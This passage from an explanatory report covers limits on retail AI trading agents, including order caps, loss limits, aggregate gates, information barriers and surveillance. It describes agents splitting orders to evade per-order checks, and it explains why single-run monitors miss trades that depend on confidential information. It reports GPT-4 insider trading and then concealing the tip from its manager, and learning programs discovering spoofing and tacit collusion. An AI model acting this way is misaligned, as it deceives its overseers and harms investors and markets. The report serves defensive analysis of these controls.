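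A cost of 0.1 percent per round trip is realistic. With a bid of $49.98 and an offer of $50.02, the gap alone costs 0.08 percent. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) estimates that round-trip costs of 0.1 to 0.2 percent can add up to 25 to 50 percentage points a year for a system that trades daily. That matches one round trip on each of about 250 trading days. The agent here makes 100 round trips a day, which takes 1,000 orders, or one every 20 seconds in a trading window of five and a half hours.

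The position cap doesn't limit how long this continues. In an account with $100,000, the agent could lose $2,500 a day for 30 trading days, until only $25,000 is left. After that, the trades would shrink with the account, and half of the remaining $25,000 would be gone in about seven more trading days. If the principal had deposited only $25,000, half of it would be gone in the first seven trading days or so.

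### Turnover, order counts and daily losses

Turnover is the total value of everything the agent buys and sells. If *T* is the turnover and *c* the cost of a round trip as a fraction of its value, the trading costs are

cost = *c* × *T* / 2

The formula divides by two because a $25,000 round trip adds $50,000 to turnover. To keep trading costs at or below $250 a day when *c* is 0.1 percent, the principal needs a turnover limit of 2 × $250 / 0.001 = $500,000.

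A limit on the number of orders has a similar effect, because 100 orders of at most $5,000 each can't exceed $500,000 in total. It is less precise, since an agent that makes 100 purchases of $50 uses up the allowance with $5,000 of turnover. But an order limit also covers orders that never execute, which turnover leaves out.

A rate limit caps the number of orders in a short period. A limit of ten orders a minute would have stopped Citigroup's 600 orders a second, but it still allows 3,300 orders in the example's trading window. A daily loss limit stops the agent once the account has lost a set amount.

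| Limit | Setting | Round trips before it stops the agent | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | $500,000 a day | 10 | $250 |
| Number of orders | 100 a day | 10 | $250 |
| Order rate | 10 a minute | It doesn't stop the agent | $2,500 after 100 round trips |
| Daily loss | $500 | 20 | $500 |

The first two limits depend on an assumption about trading costs. If AAA's bid is $49.50 and its offer is $50.50, a round trip costs about 2 percent, and ten round trips lose $5,000 before either limit applies. The daily loss limit would stop the agent after the first round trip. A principal therefore needs a loss limit as well as a limit on turnover or orders.

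A refilling allowance can replace separate limits per minute and per day. If it holds at most 20 orders and gains 10 an hour, the agent can send 20 orders at once but no more than 75 in the whole trading window. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) uses this kind of allowance for an agent's temporary extra permissions, and sub-agents share it. Each request costs more if the agent has recently made others, including ones that the system refused:

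cost factor = 1 + *λ* × Σ 2^(−*age* / *half-life*)

The sum runs over all earlier requests, and *λ* sets how strongly they count. If *λ* is 0.5 and the half-life is ten minutes, a request made right after four others costs three times the normal amount. After an hour without requests, the next one costs almost the normal amount. A broker that applied this to orders would slow down a faulty program that keeps resending a rejected order.

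*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* describes a fleet of crypto agents, most of which traded simulated money at live prices. The agents lost $217,000 in seven weeks and would have lost $148,000 without fees, so fees account for about a third of the loss. Real trading costs would probably have been higher, because the simulation executed every order at the current price, whatever its size. Limiting turnover would have reduced these costs, but it would not have made the losing trades profitable.

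Users of that fleet could set a trading frequency from 1 to 5, but their written strategies routinely overrode it. A frequency setting limits trading only if something outside the model enforces it. Agents that followed price trends at the highest frequency setting held only about 11 percent of all positions but accounted for 128 of the 205 forced closures of losing positions. Trend-following agents at lower settings held 411 positions and had no forced closures. This is a good reason to limit frequency, although users who chose the highest setting may also have taken more risk in other ways.

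### Price gaps and the daily loss limit

A daily loss limit can fail when the price jumps. Suppose the agent holds 500 shares of AAA at $50, and the principal set the limit at $500. If the price falls gradually, the broker can act at $49, when the loss reaches the limit. But if the exchange halts trading at $49.60 because of news and the next trade is at $44, the loss jumps from $200 to $3,000, six times the limit. Nobody could have sold at any price in between.

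A $100 loss limit would have let the broker sell at $49.80, but only because the price fell a little before the halt. If it had jumped straight from $50 to $44, no loss limit would have triggered in time. The loss from such a gap is the size of the position times the percentage drop, here $25,000 × 12% = $3,000. A principal who wants to lose no more than $1,000 in a 20 percent gap has to keep the position at $5,000 or less.

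The broker also needs a rule for what happens once the account reaches the limit. Selling everything prevents further losses, but it may happen at the worst price of the day. Blocking only new purchases leaves the account exposed to both a recovery and a further fall. In either case, the broker should cancel the agent's working buy orders, since a falling price makes them execute.

An overnight fall counts toward the daily loss limit only if the broker measures losses from the previous close rather than the morning's opening price. The limit resets each day, so an agent that loses $490 every day loses $9,800 in 20 trading days without reaching it. A weekly or monthly limit would help. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for payments by agents, tracks total spending over rolling daily, weekly and monthly periods, and a broker could do the same for losses.

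### Small orders that add up

Splitting an order is the simplest way around the single-order cap. If the broker refuses an order for $6,000, the agent can send two for $3,000. This is often legitimate, because a large order in a thinly traded stock can move the price, and several small ones may get a better average price. But if the $6,000 order was a mistake, splitting it still lets the agent trade the full amount.

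Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe the same problem with a purchasing agent. The company's policy requires approval for purchases above $100 and limits spending to $250 a day. The agent makes three $90 purchases, each below the approval threshold, for a total of $270. The system doesn't add up the purchases, so checking each one more accurately would not help. The researchers call this a cumulative sum violation and compare it to structuring, such as dividing a large cash deposit into smaller ones to avoid a reporting requirement.

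To prevent this, a broker could add up an agent's buy orders for one stock over ten minutes and reject any order that takes the total above the $5,000 cap. The second order for $3,000 would then fail. This check still permits about $165,000 of purchases a day if the agent sells in between, so it does not replace the position cap or the turnover limit. The total must also include orders from everyone who shares the limit. In an example from *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), fifty purchasing agents each stay within a $50,000 order limit but together exceed a shared limit of $250,000.

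Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested a cumulative check on an agent that shares calendar information. The user had agreed to a limit on total disclosure. Without a guard, Qwen3-30B exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each disclosure was permitted. A guard that compared each action with the stated purpose left 20 violations in 60 runs, no measurable improvement. A guard that tracked total disclosure left none and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so how often the problem occurs depends on the model.

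### What the rules on market conduct forbid

A series of small orders can also break market rules, even if it makes money. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) defines spoofing as manipulating prices by placing orders that the trader does not intend to execute. Other traders then see supply or demand that isn't real. Layering is spoofing with several such orders at different prices.

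FINRA's rule on disruptive quoting describes conduct that brokers can recognize from order records. According to National Law Review's *FINRA Issues Notice Regarding Disruptive Quoting and Trading Activity Rule Changes*, one of the two types it forbids is entering several limit orders on one side of the market that change supply and demand, trading on the other side, and then canceling the original orders. The rule applies to a "frequent pattern or practice" of this. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-22* adds that firms must not facilitate such activity, so a broker presumably can't ignore it just because the orders come from a customer's agent.

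Wash trading means creating false activity through trades that do not change who owns the shares. CertFuel's *Other Trading Practices*, a study guide for licensing exams, attributes the ban on it to FINRA Rule 6140(b). A wash sale, by contrast, occurs when an investor sells at a loss and buys substantially the same security within 30 days, and US tax law doesn't let the investor deduct that loss. The agent with 100 round trips a day would probably make many wash sales without doing any wash trading.

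An account can also trade with itself by accident. Since August 2014, firms have needed policies to prevent a pattern or practice of such self-trades by one algorithm or related ones, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-28*. Under FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations*, trades between unrelated algorithms at the same firm generally count as genuine. These provisions concern orders from within a firm, but a principal with several sub-agents can have the same problem, especially if one buys AAA while another sells it.

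For all of these rules, intent and pattern matter more than size. An agent that cancels a $5,000 buy order because of bad news has done nothing wrong, but a $300 order meant only to mislead other traders may be illegal. A size cap cannot separate genuine orders from deceptive ones, and the two can look alike when they arrive. Size still matters, because in a stock like BBB, which trades $5,000 a day, even an order within the cap can affect what others believe about demand.

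Legitimate trading can also resemble a forbidden pattern. Suppose an agent has three working orders to buy AAA at different prices when it reads that the company has lost a major customer. It sells 40 of the shares it already owns and then cancels the three buy orders. Doing this once would be unlikely to count as a "frequent pattern", but if it happened several times a day, the broker might ask for an explanation. A log of what the agent read and when would help the principal give one.

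An agent can manipulate the market without being instructed to. Kurshan and colleagues cite a simulation in which a trading program that learned by trial and error, with profit as its only goal, discovered spoofing. That program was not a language model acting on a customer's instructions, so the result does not show how often today's agents would spoof.

### TradeGauntlet: checking single orders and totals

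Nandi and colleagues built their simulator, TradeGauntlet, to measure what controls prevent, detect and cost. They use "gate" for a check made before an order reaches the market, and "detector" for one that examines orders afterwards and raises alerts. In one of their examples, a gate refuses an order for 60 lots (a lot is a fixed number of shares) but accepts six orders of 10 lots each at the same price, because it checks each order separately.

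The simulated market has one stock and one account under test. Background traders offer 10 lots at each of three prices on either side, so 30 lots are waiting to buy and 30 to sell. In some versions, prices react to the imbalance between the two sides:

*I* = (*B* − *A*) / (*B* + *A*)

*I* is (*B* − *A*) / (*B* + *A*), where *B* is the number of lots waiting to buy and *A* is the number waiting to sell. In one version, quotes move up by two ticks (the smallest price steps) when *I* exceeds 0.4. If 30 lots are waiting on each side, six additional buy orders for 10 lots each raise *I* to (90 − 30) / (90 + 30) = 0.5, which is enough to move the quotes. Two such orders would raise *I* only to (50 − 30) / (50 + 30) = 0.25, below the threshold.

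The agents were Claude Haiku 5.5 in 1,440 sessions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 240. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the current orders in the market, its own open orders and trades, and the reasons for any rejections, and could reply with new orders. In one task, it had to buy 40 lots cheaply. In the other, it had to offer both to buy and to sell, without ever being more than 30 lots long or short. Half the sessions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

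Every session had a limit on the worst-case position. The gates added further checks:

| Gate | What it refuses |
|---|---|
| Per-order | An order above twice the normal quantity at the best price, here about 20 lots; a third price level on the same side; an order that would trade against the account's own |
| Aggregate | All of the above, and any order that would bring the account's waiting orders on one side above about 20 lots |

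Neither model triggered a conduct alert in the buying task. Sonnet bought nearly all of the 40 lots and Haiku bought about 60 percent, and the aggregate cap reduced Haiku's share by about 5 percentage points. In the two-sided task, all the alerts were for self-trades, and none were for the patterns used to detect spoofing or layering. Without a gate, Haiku traded with itself in only 3 of 240 sessions, and the gates stopped its self-trades as completely as they stopped Sonnet's.

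Sonnet's completed trading fell by 15 percent, or 3.2 lots per session, under the aggregate gate. Nandi and colleagues don't attribute the drop mainly to the aggregate cap, because only 9 of the 89 rejected orders exceeded it, while 63 would have used too many price levels and 16 would have been self-trades. The limit on price levels, which makes layering harder, mostly hindered a model doing its assigned job. These counts don't show exactly how much trading each rule prevented, because some rejected orders may have been larger or more likely to execute than others.

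The absence of alerts is weak evidence about the models' behavior, because the gates refuse orders that would trigger the detectors. One gate refuses every self-trade, so the self-trade detector never raises an alert. Another detector raises an alert when an account's waiting orders on one side reach three times the normal quantity, but the aggregate gate caps them at twice the normal quantity. A broker that wants to know how an agent behaves should therefore keep a record of refused orders, which is the only place Sonnet's 16 refused self-trades appear.

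To test splitting, the researchers ran a script that repeatedly placed six 10-lot orders at one price and later cancelled any unfilled lots. Over 40 simulated price histories, the script gained an average of 22 tick-lots (a tick-lot is one tick of price on one lot), both without a gate and with the per-order gate. It lost an average of 26 tick-lots under the aggregate gate.

That result depends on the assumed price reaction. With a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.4, even 20 lots were enough to move the price, and the aggregate cap did not reduce the script's benefit from the price reaction. The researchers also estimated the reaction from one day of 2012 trading in five Nasdaq stocks. With the estimates for Intel and Microsoft, the script kept about half of its benefit under the cap. A cap on total waiting orders therefore seems useful against splitting, but its effect in a real market is unclear.

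The controls can also hinder scripts with legitimate tasks. The aggregate cap barely affected two scripts that carried out a large purchase gradually. One market maker, a trader that keeps offering both to buy and to sell, lost 31 percent of its volume but no measurable profit. Halving the cap had much larger effects. One of the buying scripts completed 20 percentage points less of its purchase, and two market makers could hardly trade.

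The gates could also block new orders when an account had cancelled more than 90 percent of its recent ones. In hour-long sessions with this rule and the aggregate cap, a large market maker traded 75 percent less. Agents that cancel and replace limit orders whenever prices change could trigger such a rule without doing anything wrong.

Detectors can also flag legitimate trading. A market maker that renewed its orders every 170 seconds triggered alerts in 39 of 40 sessions, while one that renewed them every 190 seconds triggered none, because the detectors only considered orders cancelled within 180 seconds. Someone therefore has to examine an alert before drawing conclusions from it.

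The study covers two models from one company in a simple market, and 7 to 8 percent of sessions were incomplete because the software could not read some replies. The models had legitimate tasks, and when the researchers asked Sonnet to devise a manipulative strategy, it refused in all 240 rounds. The absence of spoofing alerts is therefore weak evidence of how other models would behave, or how models would behave under less honest instructions.

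### What a running total cannot fix

A running total works when the rule concerns a quantity that the broker can add up, such as turnover, losses or the size of waiting orders. It fails when the total is wrong or when the rule isn't about a quantity:

| Problem | Does a running total stop it? | What the broker or principal needs |
|---|---|---|
| One purchase split into several orders | Yes | A total per stock over a short period |
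| Repeated round trips | Yes | A limit on turnover or orders |
| Orders under several identities | Only if the broker links them | A record of who controls each account |
| A value that changes after the check | Only with another check | A new calculation just before sending |
| A forbidden combination of actions | No | A record of what the agent has done |
| Trades based on forbidden information | No | Separation, or a comparison of several runs |

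Kurady and colleagues point out that even a complete record is useless if the system adds up the wrong entries. If an agent trades through two accounts and the broker treats them as separate customers, each total can be correct for its account but lower than the agent's combined total. If the system deletes records, reconstructing the combined total may be impossible.

Their example of a check that comes too early is an insurance application. Any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses needs a manager's review. The system finds $210,000 and approves the application for an automatic quote. A document then arrives showing another $75,000, but nothing checks the new total of $285,000 against the limit. A broker can make the same mistake by calculating an agent's exposure to CCC from a fund's old holdings and sending the order after the fund has published new ones.

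Some failures happen before there is any number to check. In another of their examples, each program in a chain summarizes a file for the next, and a person reviews only the last summary. By then, four of five important facts are missing, although every summary was accurate. An agent that passes a news report from one program to another could lose the word "unconfirmed" in the same way. The principal would approve a $4,000 purchase that keeps every total within its limit but is based on a rumour. Keeping the original report available on the approval screen would help.

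Controlling combinations of actions requires a different kind of record. Suppose an agent is allowed to read the principal's work email and buy shares. If it reads about an unannounced takeover and then buys shares in the target company, it may involve the principal in insider trading. Counting actions would not catch this, because the agent has read only one email and placed only one order. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a list of combinations that must not occur in one session. The system compares each new request with the agent's earlier actions and refuses any request that would complete a listed combination.

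Muruaga tested the design by inserting a harmful tool call into each agent's run, regardless of what the model would have done. In one set of tests, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100 percent to zero. The design also lowered the agents' performance on legitimate tasks by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the settings. He also proved that no listed combination can get through, but the proof assumes that the list is complete and that the system decides on one request at a time. If a principal forgets to list "read work email, then trade", the design does not block that combination.

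### A violation that no single run reveals

Banning all purchases after the agent has read the email would also block purchases that have nothing to do with it. The principal might prefer a more precise rule that lets the agent read the email and trade, as long as its trades don't depend on anything confidential in the email. Pandey and colleagues prove that no check that examines one run at a time can enforce this kind of rule without false alarms.

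Their example is an assistant that schedules meetings, but the argument also applies to trading. Suppose an agent runs twice with the same prices, public news and instructions, but reads a different email each time. In one run, the email is about lunch, and the agent buys $4,000 of AAA. In the other, the email mentions a secret offer for BBB, and the agent buys $4,000 of BBB. Both orders satisfy every limit, and public information could justify either purchase. Only comparing the two runs reveals that the email may have influenced the choice.

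For a run *t*, let *P*(*t*) be the information that the agent may use for trading and *O*(*t*) the orders it sends. The rule is that for any two runs *t* and *u*,

if *P*(*t*) = *P*(*u*), then *O*(*t*) = *O*(*u*)

With only one run, *t* and *u* are the same, so the condition is always true and the run complies. A monitor that examines runs one by one and never raises a false alarm must therefore accept every run, so it detects no violations. A better model or a more detailed record of each run would not change this.

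To illustrate the result, the researchers had nine language models review the scheduling assistant's actions one at a time. Eight never objected, and Kimi-K2.6 objected in 3 of 30 cases, about as often as in harmless ones. When shown both runs, eight models flagged the problem in all 30 cases, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. Comparing runs makes detection possible, but a reviewer can still miss the difference.

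A principal could test whether an email influenced the agent's trades by recording the agent's inputs and replaying them with and without the email. A language model may choose different stocks by chance, so one pair of runs proves little. If the agent buys BBB in 30 of 40 runs with the email and in 4 of 40 without it, the email is almost certainly influencing the trades. Finding no difference is less conclusive. Pandey and colleagues found no dependence on confidential information in 80 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but that result is still consistent with dependence in up to 3.7 percent of cases.

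It is much easier to keep the trading agent away from the email, because its orders can't depend on text it never receives. The principal then has to pass on anything in the inbox that the agent should have, such as a broker's notice about a stock split.

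## What limits on orders cannot judge

Keeping confidential email away from the agent removes one bad reason for a trade, but the agent may still misjudge a company, misunderstand the principal or believe a false report. Checking an order's size, instrument and time does not reveal these errors.

### Poor judgement

Recent tests suggest that language models have little skill at picking stocks. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) distinguishes skill from a rising market. In its simplest form, the idea is to split an agent's return *r* into two parts:

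*r* = *α* + *β* × *m*

*m* is the market's return, and *β* (beta) measures how strongly the agent's portfolio moves with the market. *α* (alpha) is the rest of the agent's return, and the only part that can reflect skill in choosing stocks. If the market gains 20 percent, an agent with half its money in an index fund and half in cash earns 10 percent before interest, and its alpha is zero.

No run in the benchmark had a statistically significant alpha, and a simple trend-following rule made more than every agent. The agents bought the stocks with the best news, but the news score predicted nothing. Their trades did no better than trades in random stocks from the same sector, and the agents sold too early. Some models ran only once per period, so the benchmark could have missed a small amount of skill.

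*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) tested agents at two points where they might still find a profit, before 598 earnings announcements and after 409 price falls on bad news. Across five models from four companies, no agent did better than buying every time. The only gains came from what the models had memorized in training. A model that has read about a company's excellent results can "predict" them in a test of past events, but it cannot have memorized next quarter's results. Of the 80 studies that Xia and colleagues examined closely, only 50 reported keeping earlier and later data properly apart.

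Zhu and Cai reach a similar conclusion from public research up to August 2026. They found no general AI method with lasting alpha after costs, although they don't rule out that private systems have it.

If an agent's picks are no better than random, they are presumably not much worse than random either, before trading costs. The larger danger is putting too much money into one bad pick, which the position cap helps prevent.

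No limit can show whether the agent is worth using. The principal can compare its returns with those of an index fund, but this takes a long time. If the agent does 2 percentage points worse per year on average, and luck moves the yearly difference by about 10 points in either direction, the uncertainty in the average after *n* years is about 10/√*n* points. Statisticians usually call a difference significant when it is roughly twice its uncertainty, so the uncertainty would have to fall to 1 point, which takes 100 years.

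### Misread instructions

Robinhood suggests telling an agent to buy $100 of a stock "every time the price decreases 2% or more in 1 day". A person would probably take this to mean at most one purchase per day. An agent that checks the price every two minutes could buy at every check while the price is down 2 percent. If the price stayed down for the example's whole trading window, the agent would make about 165 purchases and spend $16,500 instead of $100. Each order would still be only $100, and the total would stay below the $25,000 position cap.

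Robinhood also suggests rebalancing a portfolio to 20 percent in one stock and 80 percent in another. If the agent swaps the two numbers, a principal who wanted $5,000 of AAA and $20,000 of ETF1 gets the reverse. All the orders are again within the limits.

The limits work better when the mistake is an amount that is far too large. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* describes one such case. On February 22, a crypto-trading bot meant to send a small tip to a stranger on the social network X. It instead sent all its holdings, which it reported were worth about a quarter of a million dollars. Its builder had instructed it to "make no mistakes", which did not prevent the error. A cap on single transfers would have limited the loss.

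To catch the smaller mistakes, the principal can turn the instruction into numeric limits before the agent starts, such as "at most one $100 purchase a day" or "no more than $8,000 in AAA", and have the broker or a gateway enforce them. According to Finder, Robinhood's support staff can also compare an instruction with what the agent did. This comparison doesn't prevent a loss, but it may explain why one happened.

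### Inside information about a permitted stock

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on AI agents and insider trading. GPT-4 traded stocks for a simulated company that was doing badly. It received a tip about an unannounced merger and traded on it in about three-quarters of the runs, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. When its manager asked why it had made the trade, it usually cited market conditions and left out the tip.

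GPT-4 is several generations old, so that rate doesn't apply to current models. Newer Claude models did better when Pandey and colleagues tested for the use of confidential information and when Nandi and colleagues asked for a manipulative strategy. But neither experiment appears to have combined a profitable tip with pressure to make money, so neither shows what these models would do under the conditions GPT-4 faced.

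The 2023 experiment also showed that an agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it traded. To investigate a trade, a principal needs a record of what the agent read, kept by software the agent can't edit.

Banks use information barriers to separate staff who learn about upcoming deals from those who trade. A principal can do the same by running the agent on a separate computer or account without access to work files. This may be less common than it should be. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes an investor whose three Claude agents work around the clock from his laptop. Depending on the settings, such agents may be able to read other files on the machine. A barrier also fails if the principal types an inside tip into the agent's instructions.

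Surveillance can detect some trades that get past a barrier. Investigators look for unusual purchases shortly before an announcement, then for a connection between the buyer and the company. FINRA began using machine learning for market surveillance about a decade ago, according to its chief information officer, Steve Randich, in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. But surveillance comes after the trade, and one $4,000 purchase of AAA is hard to pick out among thousands of innocent ones, especially if the agent already buys AAA every week.

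### False news and false prices

An agent that reads news can act on a report that someone invented. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested how three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, respond to an unsourced headline. Each model received 108 market snapshots three times and replied each time with a single order to buy, sell or hold. Every snapshot contained a stock's recent prices, the account's holding of 300 shares and a position cap of 600 shares. Some also contained the headline, which claimed that the SEC was investigating the company's accounting.

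All three models sold the entire holding in every decision when they were shown the headline. Without it, Luna never traded on price changes alone, whereas DeepSeek sold in 89 percent of cases when the price had fallen by 6 percent and the holding was losing money.

Selling might be sensible if the report were true, and the models had no way to check it in the test. But they could have held the position or sold only part of it, and none did. Real agents often have a search tool, so they may respond more carefully. Having more agents discuss the news doesn't necessarily help because, according to the study, a team whose trades are all made by one final model will react as that model does.

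The position cap did not affect these sales, and it would not affect the sale in the running example either. Suppose the agent holds 400 shares of AAA, worth $20,000 at $50 each. A false report pushes the price down to $46, the agent sells everything, and the price recovers within the hour. The principal has lost $1,600. The single-order cap makes the agent split the sale into four orders, which it can send within a minute.

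False good news can cost the agent more. Suppose someone buys a stock, spreads a rumour that raises its price by 30 percent, and sells to those who believe it. If the agent buys $25,000 of the stock at the inflated price, it loses about $5,800 when the price returns to its old level.

| Limit | False bad news about AAA | False good news |
|---|---|---|
| Single-order cap | Splits the sale into several orders | Splits the purchase into several orders |
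| Position cap | No effect | Stops the purchases at $25,000 |
| Permitted list | No effect, because AAA is on it | Blocks the purchase unless the stock is on the list |
| Trading window | Delays the sale if the report appears overnight | Delays the purchase in the same way |

The permitted list is probably the most useful of the four limits against rumours meant to raise a price, since such rumours are easiest to profit from in small, thinly traded stocks, which the list can exclude. A principal gives up that protection by following another of Robinhood's suggestions, to have the agent search news and industry reports and build a portfolio of "little-known tickers". The trading window helps if someone corrects the rumour before the window opens.

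None of the four controls caps the total loss if the agent repeatedly trades on false reports. A loss of $1,600 every week would add up to more than $80,000 in a year, if the account held that much. A limit on monthly losses or a smaller deposit would stop the losses earlier.

Input checks reduce the chance that the agent acts on a false report. The agent's software could accept news only from selected outlets, require a second independent source, or look for an official company filing. For market data, it could compare prices from two feeds and stop trading when they disagree.

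True news often appears in one place first, so an agent that waits for a second outlet to confirm a report may sell later and at a lower price. The second outlet may also have copied the same false report. Even a reliable outlet can be wrong for a few minutes. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 fell about 1 percent before recovering.

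The price can also seem to confirm a false report. If many agents sell AAA because of a headline, its price falls, and an agent that checks the price to see whether other traders believe the headline will conclude that they do. DeepSeek's response to a 6 percent fall suggests that some agents might then sell without having read the headline.

### Many agents selling at once

Limits on one account don't restrict what thousands of accounts do together. About two million shares of AAA trade each day at $50, or $100 million. If 5,000 agents each hold $5,000 of AAA and sell on the same headline, their orders add up to $25 million, a quarter of a normal day's trading. Each agent can sell its holding in one order, which is exactly at the single-order cap.

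This risk is still small for the largest stocks because Robinhood's agent accounts hold little money so far. But agents' share of trading may grow quickly at some brokers. According to the Hindustan Times article, the head of Moomoo's US business said agents could execute about 20 percent of the broker's volume by the end of 2026. This forecast covers only one broker and comes from an executive whose company sells the service.

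In the test with the false headline, three models from three companies made the same decision every time, so spreading customers across them would not have reduced the selling. When only the price changed, Luna would have held its shares while DeepSeek sold. Agents that respond differently to price changes can trade with each other, which is the main argument that they could add liquidity. For example, an agent with Robinhood's suggested instruction to buy after a 2 percent fall buys when others want to sell.

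*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested whole markets of agents. Each agent started with some cash and four shares of an artificial stock. In every period, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earned 5 percent interest. The fair price was the average dividend divided by the interest rate, 0.7 / 0.05 = 14, and it stayed the same for all 30 periods. Human traders in the same experiment often pay far more than that, and then the price crashes.

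In the first set of markets, all 20 traders were copies of one model:

| Traders | Typical distance of the price from 14 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Close to the fair price |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Close to the fair price |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | A bubble, then a crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | A steady rise without a crash |
| Humans, average price | 20.7 | A large bubble |

(The distances are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Henning and colleagues report.) Copies of the same model therefore don't always destabilize a market. If they agree on roughly the right price, the market stays stable, but if they share a mistake, none of them trades against it. Mixing six models didn't fully solve this problem. Two of the three mixed markets stayed near the fair price, and the third developed a bubble, though a smaller one than is typical with human traders.

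The models are from 2024 or earlier, and the agents could calculate the fair price from the rules. Nobody can calculate the fair price of a real company this way, so agents trading in real markets could just as easily agree on the wrong price.

Agents may also learn to avoid competing with each other. Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), using simulated traders with private information about an asset's value. If they all trade aggressively on that information, the price adjusts quickly and their profits shrink. The simulated traders learned to trade less aggressively and earn more, without communicating or being told to cooperate.

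The programs arrived there in two ways. In some markets, they learned something like a threat. If the price suggested that one trader had been too aggressive, the others also traded aggressively for a while, and everyone earned less. In other markets, the programs shared a flaw in how they learned. After an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, they stopped trading aggressively, even though it would have been profitable on average. In both cases, prices reflected the information less well.

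These programs learned by trial and error over a very large number of simulated trades. The language model behind a retail agent normally doesn't change after each trade, and most retail customers have no private information to hold back, so the result doesn't apply directly to today's agents. Still, a cap wouldn't prevent this kind of collusion, because it only stops an agent from trading too much, and these programs collude by trading less than competitors would. The collusion would also be hard to detect through surveillance, because the traders exchange no messages and make no agreement.

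The clearest real-market example of similar strategies causing losses came in August 2007, before AI trading agents. Several hedge funds that selected stocks by computer lost heavily within a few days, while the overall market moved little. Khandani and Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), argued that at least one fund had sold a large portfolio quickly, which pushed down the prices of stocks the other funds also held and forced some of them to sell too. Zhu and Cai cite newer evidence that hedge funds marketed as using AI may lose their early advantage as the technology spreads. That could mean more funds are making the same trades, but it doesn't show that they buy and sell at the same moments.

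Limits on individual agents can even make a price fall worse. If thousands of principals set a daily loss limit of 5 percent and their brokers sell everything when an account reaches it, a fall in AAA triggers sales that push the price down further. Brokers could block new purchases instead, which avoids those sales but also removes buyers.

Exchanges have controls for the market as a whole. During regular hours, trading in all US stocks stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 percent from the previous close, and again at 13 percent, unless the fall comes late in the day. At 20 percent, trading ends for the day. Trading in a single stock pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a moving price band.

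A pause gives people time to discover that a headline is false and to place buy orders. It doesn't help much if the agents receive no new information during it, because the same model given the same headline will probably decide to sell again. The market-wide halt is also too coarse for most cases, because the index hardly moves if agents push down only AAA by 15 percent.

### Suitability and responsibility

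A trade can also be wrong for the person whose money it uses. Suppose the principal has saved $25,000 for university fees due in six months, and the agent puts all of it into AAA, BBB and ETF1. Every order complies with the token. If the holdings fall by 30 percent, the principal is $7,500 short, with little time to make up the loss. The token contains a position cap of $25,000 but no information about when the principal needs the money.

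Regulation Best Interest requires a US broker that recommends a trade to a private customer to act in that customer's best interest. Robinhood doesn't recommend the outside agents its customers connect, and its terms treat every trade by such an agent as the customer's own investment decision. Robinhood warns that the product "may not be appropriate for all investors" and makes customers assume all risk for the trades and for any use of their data by the agent's provider.

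Finder compared the terms of several services and found that all of them leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer:

| Service | What the terms make the customer responsible for | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | All trades by the agent | Separate account, notification of each trade |
| Public | Judging whether a strategy is suitable and checking the instructions | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
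| SoFi's Composer | The final decision on every trade | Customer sets rules in advance and can test them on past data |
| Coinbase for Agents | All of the customer's trading activity | Separate sub-account, limits on capital, assets and trade size |

Coinbase also offers Coinbase Advisor, a separate product registered with the SEC as an investment adviser. It has a legal duty to act in the customer's interest, but even its terms make customers responsible for their own trading.

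The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a broker fails and customers' assets are missing. It doesn't cover an agent's unwanted purchase at a solvent broker, because no assets are missing.

Regulators have mostly responded by pointing to existing rules. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) included a section on generative AI for the first time. In the January 2026 post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, described what FINRA had learned from talking to brokers about AI agents. He noted that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and that general-purpose agents may not know enough about a specialized industry. He also warned that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors or markets. Brokers were beginning to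 explore agents that execute trades and agents that monitor trading for manipulation and insider trading.

The post creates no new requirements, and Ruppert says FINRA's rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. Randich repeated this at a conference on October 15, saying that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew. He added that firms need people who are accountable for what their models do. How this applies is clear enough for a broker's own agent, but less so for one that a customer brings and the broker doesn't supervise.

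Seven members of the US House of Representatives, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), raised this problem in a letter to SEC chairman Paul Atkins on June 23, 2026. They asked 13 questions, with answers due by July 31. They asked whether using an outside agent changes or removes any of a broker's duties, including those under Regulation Best Interest, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended safeguards such as "funding limits, position limits, order-size limits", approval procedures and logs.

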